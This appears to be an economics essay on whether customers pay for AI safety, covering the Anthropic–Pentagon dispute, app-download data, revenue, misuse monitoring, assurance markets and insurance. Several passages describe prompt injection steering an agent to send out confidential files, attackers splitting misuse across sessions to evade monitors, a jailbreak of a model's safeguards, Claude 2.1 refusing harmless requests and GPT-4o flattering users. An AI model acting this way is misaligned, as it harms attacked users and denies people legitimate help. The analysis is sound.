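History supports this reply, with one complication. The airlines' taboo dates from a time when flying was dangerous, and flying became an ordinary purchase after it became safe. Fly the Branded Skies, a history of airline marketing, puts US deaths in 1929 at 61, equivalent to about 7,000 a year at today's passenger numbers. But silence did little to calm people. In 1942 a marketing professor, John H. Frederick, wrote that fear was still the main reason Americans didn't fly, well ahead of cost, and advised airlines to pool their money to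 inform the public.

Flying became safe partly because the industry learned from every crash. In Gizmodo's example, pilots forgot to lower the landing gear, so the industry installed warning systems. An airline loses little by sharing such lessons if it doesn't sell itself as safer than its rivals, but an AI company that does sell itself that way has a reason to keep its safety methods secret.

Minimum safety standards also have to be maintained. In Ryan, Hunt and colleagues' *Pilot and journalist says fault lines beginning to show* (2026), the journalist James Fallows discusses strains in US air safety, which he had described in a magazine article the day before a nationwide halt to departures. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases*, Amodei has proposed rules for AI similar to aviation's, under which the most advanced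 models would be tested and audited, and releases that fall short could be blocked or reversed. If such rules were adopted, AI companies would have less need to advertise their safety.

### How well AI fits

The safety that sold in these industries was measured by someone customers trusted, and customers could see the results when choosing a product. It also protected the person paying, and in most cases the law already kept the worst products off the market.

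A letter grade on an AI company's pricing page would be as easy to read as one in a restaurant window, but harder to keep accurate than a car's crash-test rating. A car stays the same after its test, while an AI company can change the model behind a product name overnight, and the model's behaviour also depends on the instructions and tools each business gives it. Researchers can also check crash-test results against tens of thousands of deaths a year. Everyday AI errors are frequent enough for a similar check, but there is no accident record for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

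IIHS's founders were insurers, who pay for many car crash injuries, so they had a financial reason to want accurate ratings. AI developers still do much of the testing on their own models, although a market for outside audits and certificates is growing. Even an honest grader can go wrong. Stanford GSB (2005) reports Leslie's warning that grades work less well when customers want different things, and that organisations may chase the criteria instead of real quality. A school and a security researcher would disagree about how often an assistant should refuse requests, so a single "safety" grade could mislead at least one of them.

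Privacy, reliability and security resemble the seat belt, while protection against misuse is closer to the hacked cameras.

Companies can sell safety without a legal minimum, as Ford did when it sold padding to 45% of its customers a decade before Congress passed a federal car safety law. A legal minimum matters most where the other conditions for selling safety aren't met, as with Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons, which customers can't see working.

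## How customers chose between AI companies

Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to relax its limits on military use was highly visible to customers, unlike its classifiers. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it lost its contract on 27 February. President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) values at up to $200 million.

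This was close to a natural experiment, in which one thing about a product changes and the rest stays the same. Claude and ChatGPT were essentially the same products on Sunday as on Thursday, but their makers' reputations had changed. The disputed limits also mainly protect people other than the customer. Someone who uses Claude to plan meals gets nothing from a ban on autonomous weapons, though any American might benefit from a ban on mass surveillance.

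Download figures can't separate customers who cared about autonomous weapons from customers who disliked Trump. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and some people who gave up ChatGPT pointed to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political fund. People who switched also weren't simply choosing a company with limits over one without, because according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, the Pentagon had agreed to limits in OpenAI's deal similar to those Anthropic wanted.

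### What a 295% rise hides

The most widely quoted number came from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. Its *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026) reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. The average daily change over the previous month had been 9%.

Uninstalls can't really have been growing by 9% a day, since at that rate they would have been 13 times as high after 30 days. Averaging daily percentage changes overstates growth when the numbers fluctuate. If uninstalls rise by half one day and fall by a third the next, they end where they began, but the average daily change is an 8% increase.

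The 295% increase also doesn't measure how many people left. If 20,000 Americans delete ChatGPT on an ordinary day, 79,000 did so that Saturday, and if the ordinary number is 100,000, then 395,000 did. Either total would be small compared with ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users worldwide, an OpenAI figure quoted by 9to5Mac. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and ChatGPT also works in a web browser.

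Sensor Tower's comparison with the preceding 30 days is more useful. From 28 February to 3 March, the daily uninstall rate averaged three times its level in those 30 days, an increase of 200%. Over four days, that adds up to about eight extra days' worth of ordinary uninstalls.

According to the firm's figures in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026), Claude's US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, doubling in two days. ChatGPT's fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, to 17% below Friday's level. Some of that fall may be an ordinary weekend dip.

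These figures are estimates, and the firms that make them disagree. Appfigures estimated that Claude's downloads rose 88% on Saturday and passed ChatGPT's in the US that day. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude passed ChatGPT on Monday 2 March. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows ChatGPT still ahead on Saturday and Sunday. The firms agree that Claude's downloads jumped and that it reached the top of Apple's US chart on Saturday.

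QuitGPT, the online boycott campaign, claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but this figure is less useful because it combines people who cancelled a subscription with those who shared a message or registered on its website. OpenAI took the reaction seriously. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded within days that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* reports.

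### How long the shift lasted

ChatGPT was back at the top of the chart by 9 March, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs OpenAI App Store war* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show. But the chart mostly reflects new downloads, so an app can drop in rank while keeping all the users it gained.

Daily use is a better guide, and Claude's gains there lasted. Apptopia estimated that Claude had under 2% of daily users among the leading US chatbot apps in December, about 4% in February and 10% in March. A month later, Apptopia reported that Claude's share had reached 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's had fallen from 45.3% in January to 38.1%.

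The Pentagon deal can't explain all of ChatGPT's decline. ChatGPT's share was almost 52% six months before March and had fallen every month since December. Claude's new share didn't all come from ChatGPT, either. Claude gained 11.6 percentage points between January and April while ChatGPT lost 7.2, so at least 4.4 points came from smaller apps or from people new to chatbots.

Apptopia credits Claude's rise mainly to a better product and paid install campaigns, and much less to support for its stand. Claude had been climbing since late January. It entered the top ten in Apple's US App Store on 13 February, after a Super Bowl ad that mocked the introduction of ads in ChatGPT and two weeks before the contract collapsed.

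That explanation fits the spring better than the last weekend of February. Tech Newsday reports that Claude climbed more than 20 places in the week before it reached number one, so it must have dropped out of the top 20 after the Super Bowl. The advertisement's effect had mostly worn off by then, and the dispute is the obvious cause of the second jump.

Most likely, the dispute persuaded people to try Claude and they stayed because they liked it. Apptopia found that Claude's churn, the rate at which users abandon the app, had fallen by 20 percentage points over seven months, most of them before the dispute. Sensor Tower's later *State of AI* report, as summarised in Particle.news' *ChatGPT Loses Majority Share as Gemini and Claude Close the Gap*, describes Claude's gains from the uninstalls as short-term, but still puts Claude at about 10.3% of the global market at the end of May.

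Both chatbots have free versions and charge about $20 a month for their basic paid plans, so even a person who valued Anthropic's limits at one cent had reason to switch. None of this therefore measures willingness to pay. The result is still better than that of the Berlin DVD experiment, where privacy won no extra customers even at equal prices. Publicity may explain the difference, since millions of people had heard about the Pentagon dispute.

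### More trusted than used

By June, when Zou surveyed American users, Claude was still a minor product for most of them.

| Share of US users, June 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used it in the past month | 86% | 77% | 34% |
| Main assistant | 58% | 25% | 7% |
| Main assistant for coding | 39% | 15% | 33% |
| Its users who have any paid plan | 32% | 18% | 34% |
| Non-users aware of it who rank it among their three most trusted | 54% | 60% | 41% |

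Zou's 7% is consistent with Apptopia's 13.1% because somebody who opens both Claude and ChatGPT every day counts as a daily user of each but has only one main assistant. The number of people who had Claude as their main assistant was about a fifth of the number who had used it in the past month, compared with about two thirds for ChatGPT.

Yet Claude did best on trust. Of the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher and 41% ChatGPT. Claude also ranked above Gemini, 66% to 34%. But the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT were under a third of the sample, and people who know Claude well enough to rank it are unlikely to be typical.

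Zou concludes that Claude earns trust through use rather than reputation. Among its users, 76% ranked it in their top three, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. Part of that gap must exist because people avoid products they distrust, but 41% is still a poor result for a company that had recently given up a government contract over its principles. ChatGPT and Gemini did better on trust among people who knew of them but didn't use them, although the few people who don't use ChatGPT may be unusual.

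Claude's share is significantly higher for coding than for companionship, where users reveal more about themselves. If trust were what drew people to Claude, its share should be higher for companionship.

Consumers also don't seem to pay more readily for the assistant they trust more. Claude has a slightly higher share of paying users than ChatGPT, but the difference comes from employers and schools. Only 23% of Claude's users pay for a personal plan, compared with 25% of ChatGPT's. Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, went further in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, calling Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform."

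### A customer that wanted fewer limits

Anthropic's restriction attracted new users but lost it the US government as a customer. Replacing $200 million would take about 830,000 new customers paying $20 a month for a year. Apptopia estimated that people downloaded Claude 7.4 million times in March, so about one in nine of those downloads would have had to lead to a year-long subscription. That is possible, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how many did, and some of those customers would have subscribed without the restriction.

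The government also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a harsher punishment than the lost contract because it threatened the company's business with other military contractors. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, and says customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

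Amodei defended the limits partly as protection for the buyer, arguing that AI wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put American troops at risk. The Pentagon evidently didn't think it needed this protection. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, agrees that AI is unreliable but blames Amodei for the misunderstanding. "He caused this mess", she told the Associated Press, because in her view no company had done more to exaggerate what these systems can do. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, shared a post calling Anthropic's troubles a "Hype Tax". Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute praised Anthropic for being willing to stand up to the government despite the potential for great harm to itself.

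In June the same government objected that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) describes an export-control order that forced the company to shut off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. Anthropic believed the order was prompted by a method of getting around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the flaws the method exposed were minor and that other public models could also find them. The government had wanted fewer restrictions on its own use as a customer, but as a regulator it wanted stronger ones on everyone else's, so a company couldn't fully satisfy it with a single level of safety.

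### Where Anthropic's revenue comes from

Anthropic is the obvious test of whether customers will pay for safety, because it has made safety central to its identity and has grown very fast. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. It is hard to tell what its customers were paying for.

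Businesses must have supplied most of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue growth, rather than consumers reacting to the Pentagon dispute. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) gives second-quarter revenue as $11.6 billion, which leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Consumers on $20 monthly plans could account for the $6.9 billion increase only if about 115 million new ones had signed up.

More than 11,900 customers were paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year before, and about 250 were paying more than $10 million. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the nine months to September. As a group, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%.

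That last figure is evidence against safety as the main driver of growth. A bank might have picked Claude over a competitor in 2025 because of Claude's reputation for safety, but that reputation doesn't easily explain why the bank spent nine times as much in 2026, unless it persuaded the bank to trust Claude with far more work. The simpler explanation is that Claude could do more work by then, especially programming.

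The supply-chain designation didn't stop this growth. Revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute, but we can't tell from the published totals whether it would have grown faster otherwise.

### Safety or better code

Business buyers tell surveyors that they care about safety. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed 600 IT decision-makers for *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. Asked why they had moved to a new language model, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% new capabilities. These figures are too close to rank, and "security and safety" combines protection against hackers with every other kind of safety. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic, so it profits if people believe that companies want safety, which is Anthropic's speciality.

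In the same report, Menlo found that Anthropic's share of the business market had doubled from 12% to 24%, and linked this to companies switching when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the best model available. This weakens the safety explanation, because Anthropic had been just as committed to safety a year earlier, when its models were weaker and its share was half as large.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by nearly 150% in the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to a period when Claude compared less well with its rivals. Users disliked several Opus releases, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and some customers objected to Anthropic's rules on keeping data from Fable. Summer may also have reduced demand. Anthropic's commitment to safety presumably hadn't weakened enough in three months to explain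 the slowdown, so other factors were affecting its sales.

Many customers can switch quickly to a better or cheaper model. Anthropic earned 80% of its revenue in the first half from usage charges, and Franzen notes that much of its business involves no long-term commitment. Switching is especially easy on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. The most used model there in February came from the Chinese company MiniMax, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fifth. Developers on OpenRouter had little interest in paying extra for a company's principles, but large corporations, which usually buy from Anthropic directly or through a big cloud provider, may choose differently.

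Price matters to corporations too. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were becoming aware of how much they spend on Claude. The investor's concern carries more weight than praise would have, because investors have a reason to flatter the company.

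Claude's success with programmers may owe something to low prices. TBPN Digest reports that an internal analysis at Cursor estimated that Anthropic provides $5,000 of computing for a $200 Claude Code subscription. Cursor sells a competing coding tool, which is a reason to treat the figure with caution. But programmers who get a discount close to that size have a reason to subscribe whether or not they care about safety.

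Warning that a model is dangerous can also advertise its capability, which makes it harder to tell whether customers chose a company for its safety or for its capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release publicly, partly because of its ability to find security flaws. A corporate buyer could take that as a warning or as news that Anthropic had the best model for cybersecurity. Two months later, the company released Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards.

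Thompson sympathises with cynics who call such announcements scaremongering as marketing, though he thinks the cautious rollout was probably justified. His own criticism is that Anthropic's sincere belief in its commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its own business aggressively. On that view, the company could be sincere about safety and still make the same choices as a purely commercial rival. Barnes (2026), in *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, likewise grants that the company has tried to ensure its products are safe, but thinks troubling questions remain.

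Anthropic told investors less about its willingness to make sacrifices for safety than its reputation might suggest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's public purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That suggests its managers and lawyers didn't expect a promise of sacrifice to attract shareholders, although lawyers also discourage promises that could lead to a lawsuit.

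Anthropic estimates in its filing that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is roughly $1.7–2.3 billion. Not all of these customers were dangerous, since a company's terms also cover purely commercial matters. Still, an AI company that strictly enforced its rules would lose some paying customers, and less careful competitors could pick them up.

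### Monitoring that customers refused

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention on every platform for Mythos-class models, its most capable ones, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The requirement applied even to businesses that had arranged for zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their requests or Claude's answers. Many of Anthropic's best customers disliked this safeguard. Consumers saw no change, because the company already kept their data for safety purposes.

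The company had a good reason, because a skilled attacker can split a cyberattack into many harmless-looking tasks and spread them over several sessions and accounts. A program that checks each request and then deletes it will miss the pattern. Monitoring also gives the customer some benefit, since it can reveal that a thief is using their stolen login, but much of the benefit goes to whoever the attacker would have targeted.

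Banks, hospitals and law firms had good reasons to refuse to let another company store confidential information. Many operate under rules about who may see it, and some would first have had to notify all their clients and rewrite contracts. Storing the information was a safeguard for the public, but it conflicted with one that protects the buyer. Like the consumers in Zou's experiment, businesses objected to outsiders reading their data.

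In August, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a system to detect patterns of misuse without seeing the underlying requests or answers, which could give customers an alternative to Anthropic's data retention requirement. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from businesses.

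Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, works roughly as follows:

1. The customer can keep the activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.
3. Any warning goes to the customer, whose own staff investigate. No Anthropic employee has to look at the data.

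According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers helped design the safeguards, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. One customer says the safeguards let it use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it couldn't before. Anthropic chose these testimonials, but they are believable, because a bank can't use a model that requires it to share data it can't legally share.

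The system keeps much of the original protection. An employer wants to know if an employee is misusing Claude or a thief has stolen a password, and will probably act on the warning. The system works less well if the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the warning then goes to the wrongdoer.

Anthropic promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the system's public beta on 25 November, nearly three months after the announcement. During that period, Anthropic gave up the stored data that it had said effective detection requires.

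Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards, although customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for the storage. So there is no price to indicate how much customers value monitoring. The episode does show that buyers' demand for privacy was strong enough to change the policy of a company unusually concerned about misuse, and that competition can lead engineers to find a design that allows both privacy and monitoring for misuse.

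### Refusals and a missed friend

Customers also object when a safeguard gets in the way of their work. In 2023 users of Claude 2.1 complained that it refused harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a computer program. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised fewer unnecessary refusals. Customers can object to such refusals and still want safety, because refusing to explain how to close a program protects nobody. But a company that tries to block dangerous requests will also block some harmless ones by mistake, and the customers who notice are the ones who made the harmless requests.

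Anthropic's engineers have greatly reduced this burden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a filter that raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. That is about four extra refusals per 1,000 requests on average, though a biologist might get many more and a novelist almost none. Amodei later gave a figure of close to 5% on some models, which suggests that the added computing cost has also fallen.

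Many supporters of the campaign to bring back GPT-4o wanted the qualities that OpenAI was trying to reduce. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. On 7 August it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu for most users. OpenAI reported that, in tests designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5.

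Many users were distraught. Some described GPT-4o as a friend and found its successor cold, while others missed its style for creative writing or resented losing a tool without notice. Within days OpenAI brought the old model back, but only for paying subscribers. Free users who wanted it had to subscribe for $20 a month, so any who did were paying for a more flattering assistant. Such purchases parallel the *PRISM-X* result, in which people bid more for models that also flattered them more.

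There seem to have been few such people. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, it said that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that means 0.1% of 900 million weekly users, about 900,000 people still chose it, equal to close to 2% of the 50 million subscribers OpenAI had reported. Most customers accepted the less flattering default once they got used to it. A loud campaign can therefore exaggerate demand for a less safe product, just as a boycott can for a safer one.

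### Investors and the delayed training run

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the shares closed 17% higher on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Terrats wrote in Fortune that they fell below $83 within a week.

Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. By 4 December, the company's shares were at around $120, about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. The share price alone does not show whether investors rewarded the delay.

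A rough calculation shows why the share price can't support that. Suppose the delay pushes all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, and investors require a return of 12% a year. Those profits are then worth 1.3% less today, or about $23 billion for a company worth $1.75 trillion. That is a lot of money to give up for safety, but shares that go from under $83 to around $120 in little more than a week can easily move more than 1.3% in a day for no clear reason.

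The delay could cost more if rivals used the six weeks to win customers permanently, or less if it only moved some spending into the new year. Investors also had other news to consider from the same essay, in which Amodei said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and proposed laws that would slow its competitors too. An investor who expected such laws to pass might value the shares more highly even without caring about safety.

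Economists usually deal with this by comparing a company's shares with those of similar companies on the day of an announcement. Anthropic had been public for 11 days, which was too short to establish how its shares normally move with the market.

The share price shows that shareholders don't treat every deliberate delay as a disaster and sell at whatever price they can get, but not that they would accept a lower return for the sake of safety. People who buy at $120 may expect $150, and because the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, shareholders who dislike a delay can do little except sell. Testing whether they would accept a lower return would require a much larger sacrifice, such as a year's delay that no competitor matched.

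## The trade in AI security, testing, audit and insurance

After a bank chooses an AI model, it can pay other firms to make the model safer to use. These firms sell monitoring, testing, audits, insurance and protection against attacks. Most of these services are optional, so sales show which ones businesses will pay for separately from the AI itself.

### What companies buy

Security firms protect AI systems against attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. An agent that follows them could send confidential files to the attacker. The company running the agent would bear much of the loss, so it has good reason to pay for protection. According to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026*, 111 firms in the UK offer security for AI systems. Of these, 57% advertise protection for the models themselves,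 and 21% advertise red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Monitoring services watch an AI system while it works. Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive AI, sells a monitor called Watcher to businesses whose programmers use AI agents. According to the company's *AI Agent Monitoring*, Watcher compares each action with what the person asked for and blocks risky ones, such as a change to a live system that nobody requested. Customers pay mainly to avoid damage to their own software and leaks of their data.

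AI developers commission outside tests before releasing a model, and organisations that use AI commission tests of products before buying them. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* lists reasons why defence and security bodies commission tests, including the serious consequences of errors and the need to check suppliers' claims. These bodies turn to outside firms partly because they lack skilled staff.

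Testing a developer's most capable models can also protect the public, for instance by revealing that a model would help someone build a weapon. But the developer decides how much the testers see. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that some recent incidents arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to have caught them, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would gain from such access. A developer that mainly wants to reassure customers has reason to prefer testing only the finished model, because that exposes fewer of its secrets.

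Companies usually buy audits and certificates to satisfy a regulator or a customer. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, so employers pay for audits that protect job applicants. Certificates for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 cover how an organisation manages its AI, so an organisation could hold one and still be using an unreliable model. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is working on accreditation for these certificates.

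### A billion pounds of assurance

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimates that 524 firms supply AI assurance in the UK. It estimates that they employ 12,572 people and generate £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is roughly revenue minus spending on goods and services from other firms.

Only 84 of these firms specialise in assurance. The others include 225 AI developers, 182 firms with other lines of business, and 33 "in-house adopters", which use AI themselves. DSIT left out universities and nonprofits, but it counted advice and training as assurance, along with technical tests. So the £1 billion is far more than companies pay outsiders to check their AI.

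| UK estimate | Firms | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All AI assurance (2024) | 524 | £1.01 billion value added |
| AI assurance specialists (2024) | 84 | £0.36 billion value added |
| Specialists in security for AI (2026) | 32 | £69.4 million revenue |
| All cyber security (2026) | 2,603 | £14.7 billion revenue |

Firms that specialise in security for AI earn about half a percent of the UK's cyber security revenue. This figure excludes AI work by 79 broader security firms, which the researchers couldn't separate from the rest of those firms' business. The specialists' combined staff grew from 277 to 417 in a year because new small firms appeared. Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* had found only 14 specialists the year before, and average firm size fell from 20 people to 13.

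DSIT, which wants the AI assurance industry to grow, has published two very different forecasts for the market. It first expected the market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. Ten months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the possible figure to more than £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption came down. From £1.01 billion in 2024, the lower forecast requires growth of about 18% a year and the higher one about 30%.

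DSIT found that most buyers of AI assurance want to protect their reputation, but in ordinary cyber security, many customers buy only when they must. One small security firm told the UK government's researchers that 90% of the time, companies come to it because they need protection to meet a government contract or win other work. A larger firm said its biggest competition was "do nothing". If customers still behave this way after decades of hacking, firms that sell AI assurance will probably depend heavily on laws and contracts that require it.

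Buyers of assurance also face a lemons problem, because they can't easily tell a good audit from a bad one. The UK government's roadmap acknowledges that the quality of the services on sale is unclear. It cites an estimate by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that as many as 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm. Auditors complain that clients withhold the information they need.

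### What investors have bought

New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) puts investment in specialised AI safety companies at $369 million in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first five months of 2026. New Market Pitch sells market reports, so it has an incentive to make the market look exciting.

Three companies raised over 80% of the 2026 total. Goodfire and LMArena raised $150 million each, and WitnessAI, which monitors companies' use of AI, raised $58 million. LMArena is best known for ranking AI models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. This measures popularity more than safety, and flattery can make a model popular. Excluding LMArena reduces the 2026 total by a third.

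Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that the $150 million round valued the company at $1.25 billion and that the investors included Salesforce and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Anthropic had joined an earlier $50 million round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. These sums show that investors expect interpretability to make money, but not that customers are already paying for it.

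Large security companies have bought many of the startups that protect AI systems. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Protect AI, SentinelOne to buy Prompt Security, Check Point to buy Lakera, and CrowdStrike to buy Pangea. F5, which sells software for running and protecting websites, agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI. The buyers can add AI protection to products that thousands of companies already use. Guardrails are filters that block harmful requests and answers. New Market Pitch found no company specialising in them among those that raised money in early 2026. Guardrails seem to be turning into a feature of broader products, as antivirus software did.

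### Turning safety into a discount

Insurance could reward companies for being careful. Suppose an AI agent gives a company a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million. The expected loss is $100,000, and an insurer that adds 50% for its costs and profit will charge $150,000. Monitoring that costs $30,000 a year would cut the chance of a loss to 0.4% and the premium to $60,000. After paying for the monitoring, the company would save $60,000 a year.

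A company that knew these odds would buy the monitoring even without insurance, since it prevents $60,000 of expected loss. But one company rarely has enough accidents to learn what prevents them. An insurer with thousands of customers can learn this by comparing their claims, and can refuse to cover a company that hasn't tested its system. But if the insurer can't tell careful customers from careless ones, it has to charge them all the same price and can't offer the discount.

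AI is hard to insure because many customers may use the same model, so one flaw could harm them all at once. With 1,000 customers like the one above, each paying $150,000, the insurer collects $150 million a year. If their accidents are unrelated, it can expect about ten claims a year, worth $100 million, and will almost never see more than 20. But if the only danger is a flaw in a model they all use, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owe $10 billion in the other. Claims still average $100 million a year, but the insurer could go bankrupt.

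The problem can arise within a single factory. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes an entire defective production run, so that what would have been one faulty item becomes thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have few past losses from which to estimate the odds.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons compares it with the "silent cyber" cover of twenty years ago, when insurers paid for hacking losses they had never priced. Insurers then excluded those losses from ordinary policies, and a separate market for cyber insurance developed.

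In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

- The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
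- A narrower version removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- Another removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies that insure a company's products and completed work.

The broadest exclusion could cover many claims, because it applies to any harm "arising out of" generative AI. If an engineer uses a chatbot while designing a ladder and a customer later falls off it, the insurer might refuse to pay. Lyons expects a new generation of disputes over such cases.

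By September, the exclusion was already on thousands of commercial general liability policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that AI exclusions were also spreading through professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

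Silent cover gave companies little reason to use AI carefully, because careful and careless companies paid the same premium. An exclusion forces a company to bear its own losses. But it also means that no insurer inspects the company's AI or offers a discount for testing it, and the company may be unable to compensate the people it injures.

Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has guaranteed the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Another startup, the AI Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard. These policies come closest to the discount in the example, because the insurer must assess a system before pricing the risk, but they mostly suit frequent, measurable mistakes.

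### Insurers and auditors as regulators

Liability insurance is unusual in this trade because it pays people other than the buyer. Some legal scholars and economists therefore want to require AI developers to carry it, so that they would pay premiums based on the danger they create.

Compulsory insurance could change the outcome in the earlier example, where a $10 billion developer turns down a $20 million safeguard against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If the law required $100 billion of cover, the expected claims would be $100 million, and the premium would have to be at least that high. The safeguard would then pay for itself five times over, provided the insurer recognised its value and lowered the premium.

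That condition is hard to meet, because insurers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from. They would have to rely on expert judgement and on tests that developers can partly control. Few insurers could pay $100 billion, so governments would probably have to back the insurance, as the US government does for nuclear accidents.

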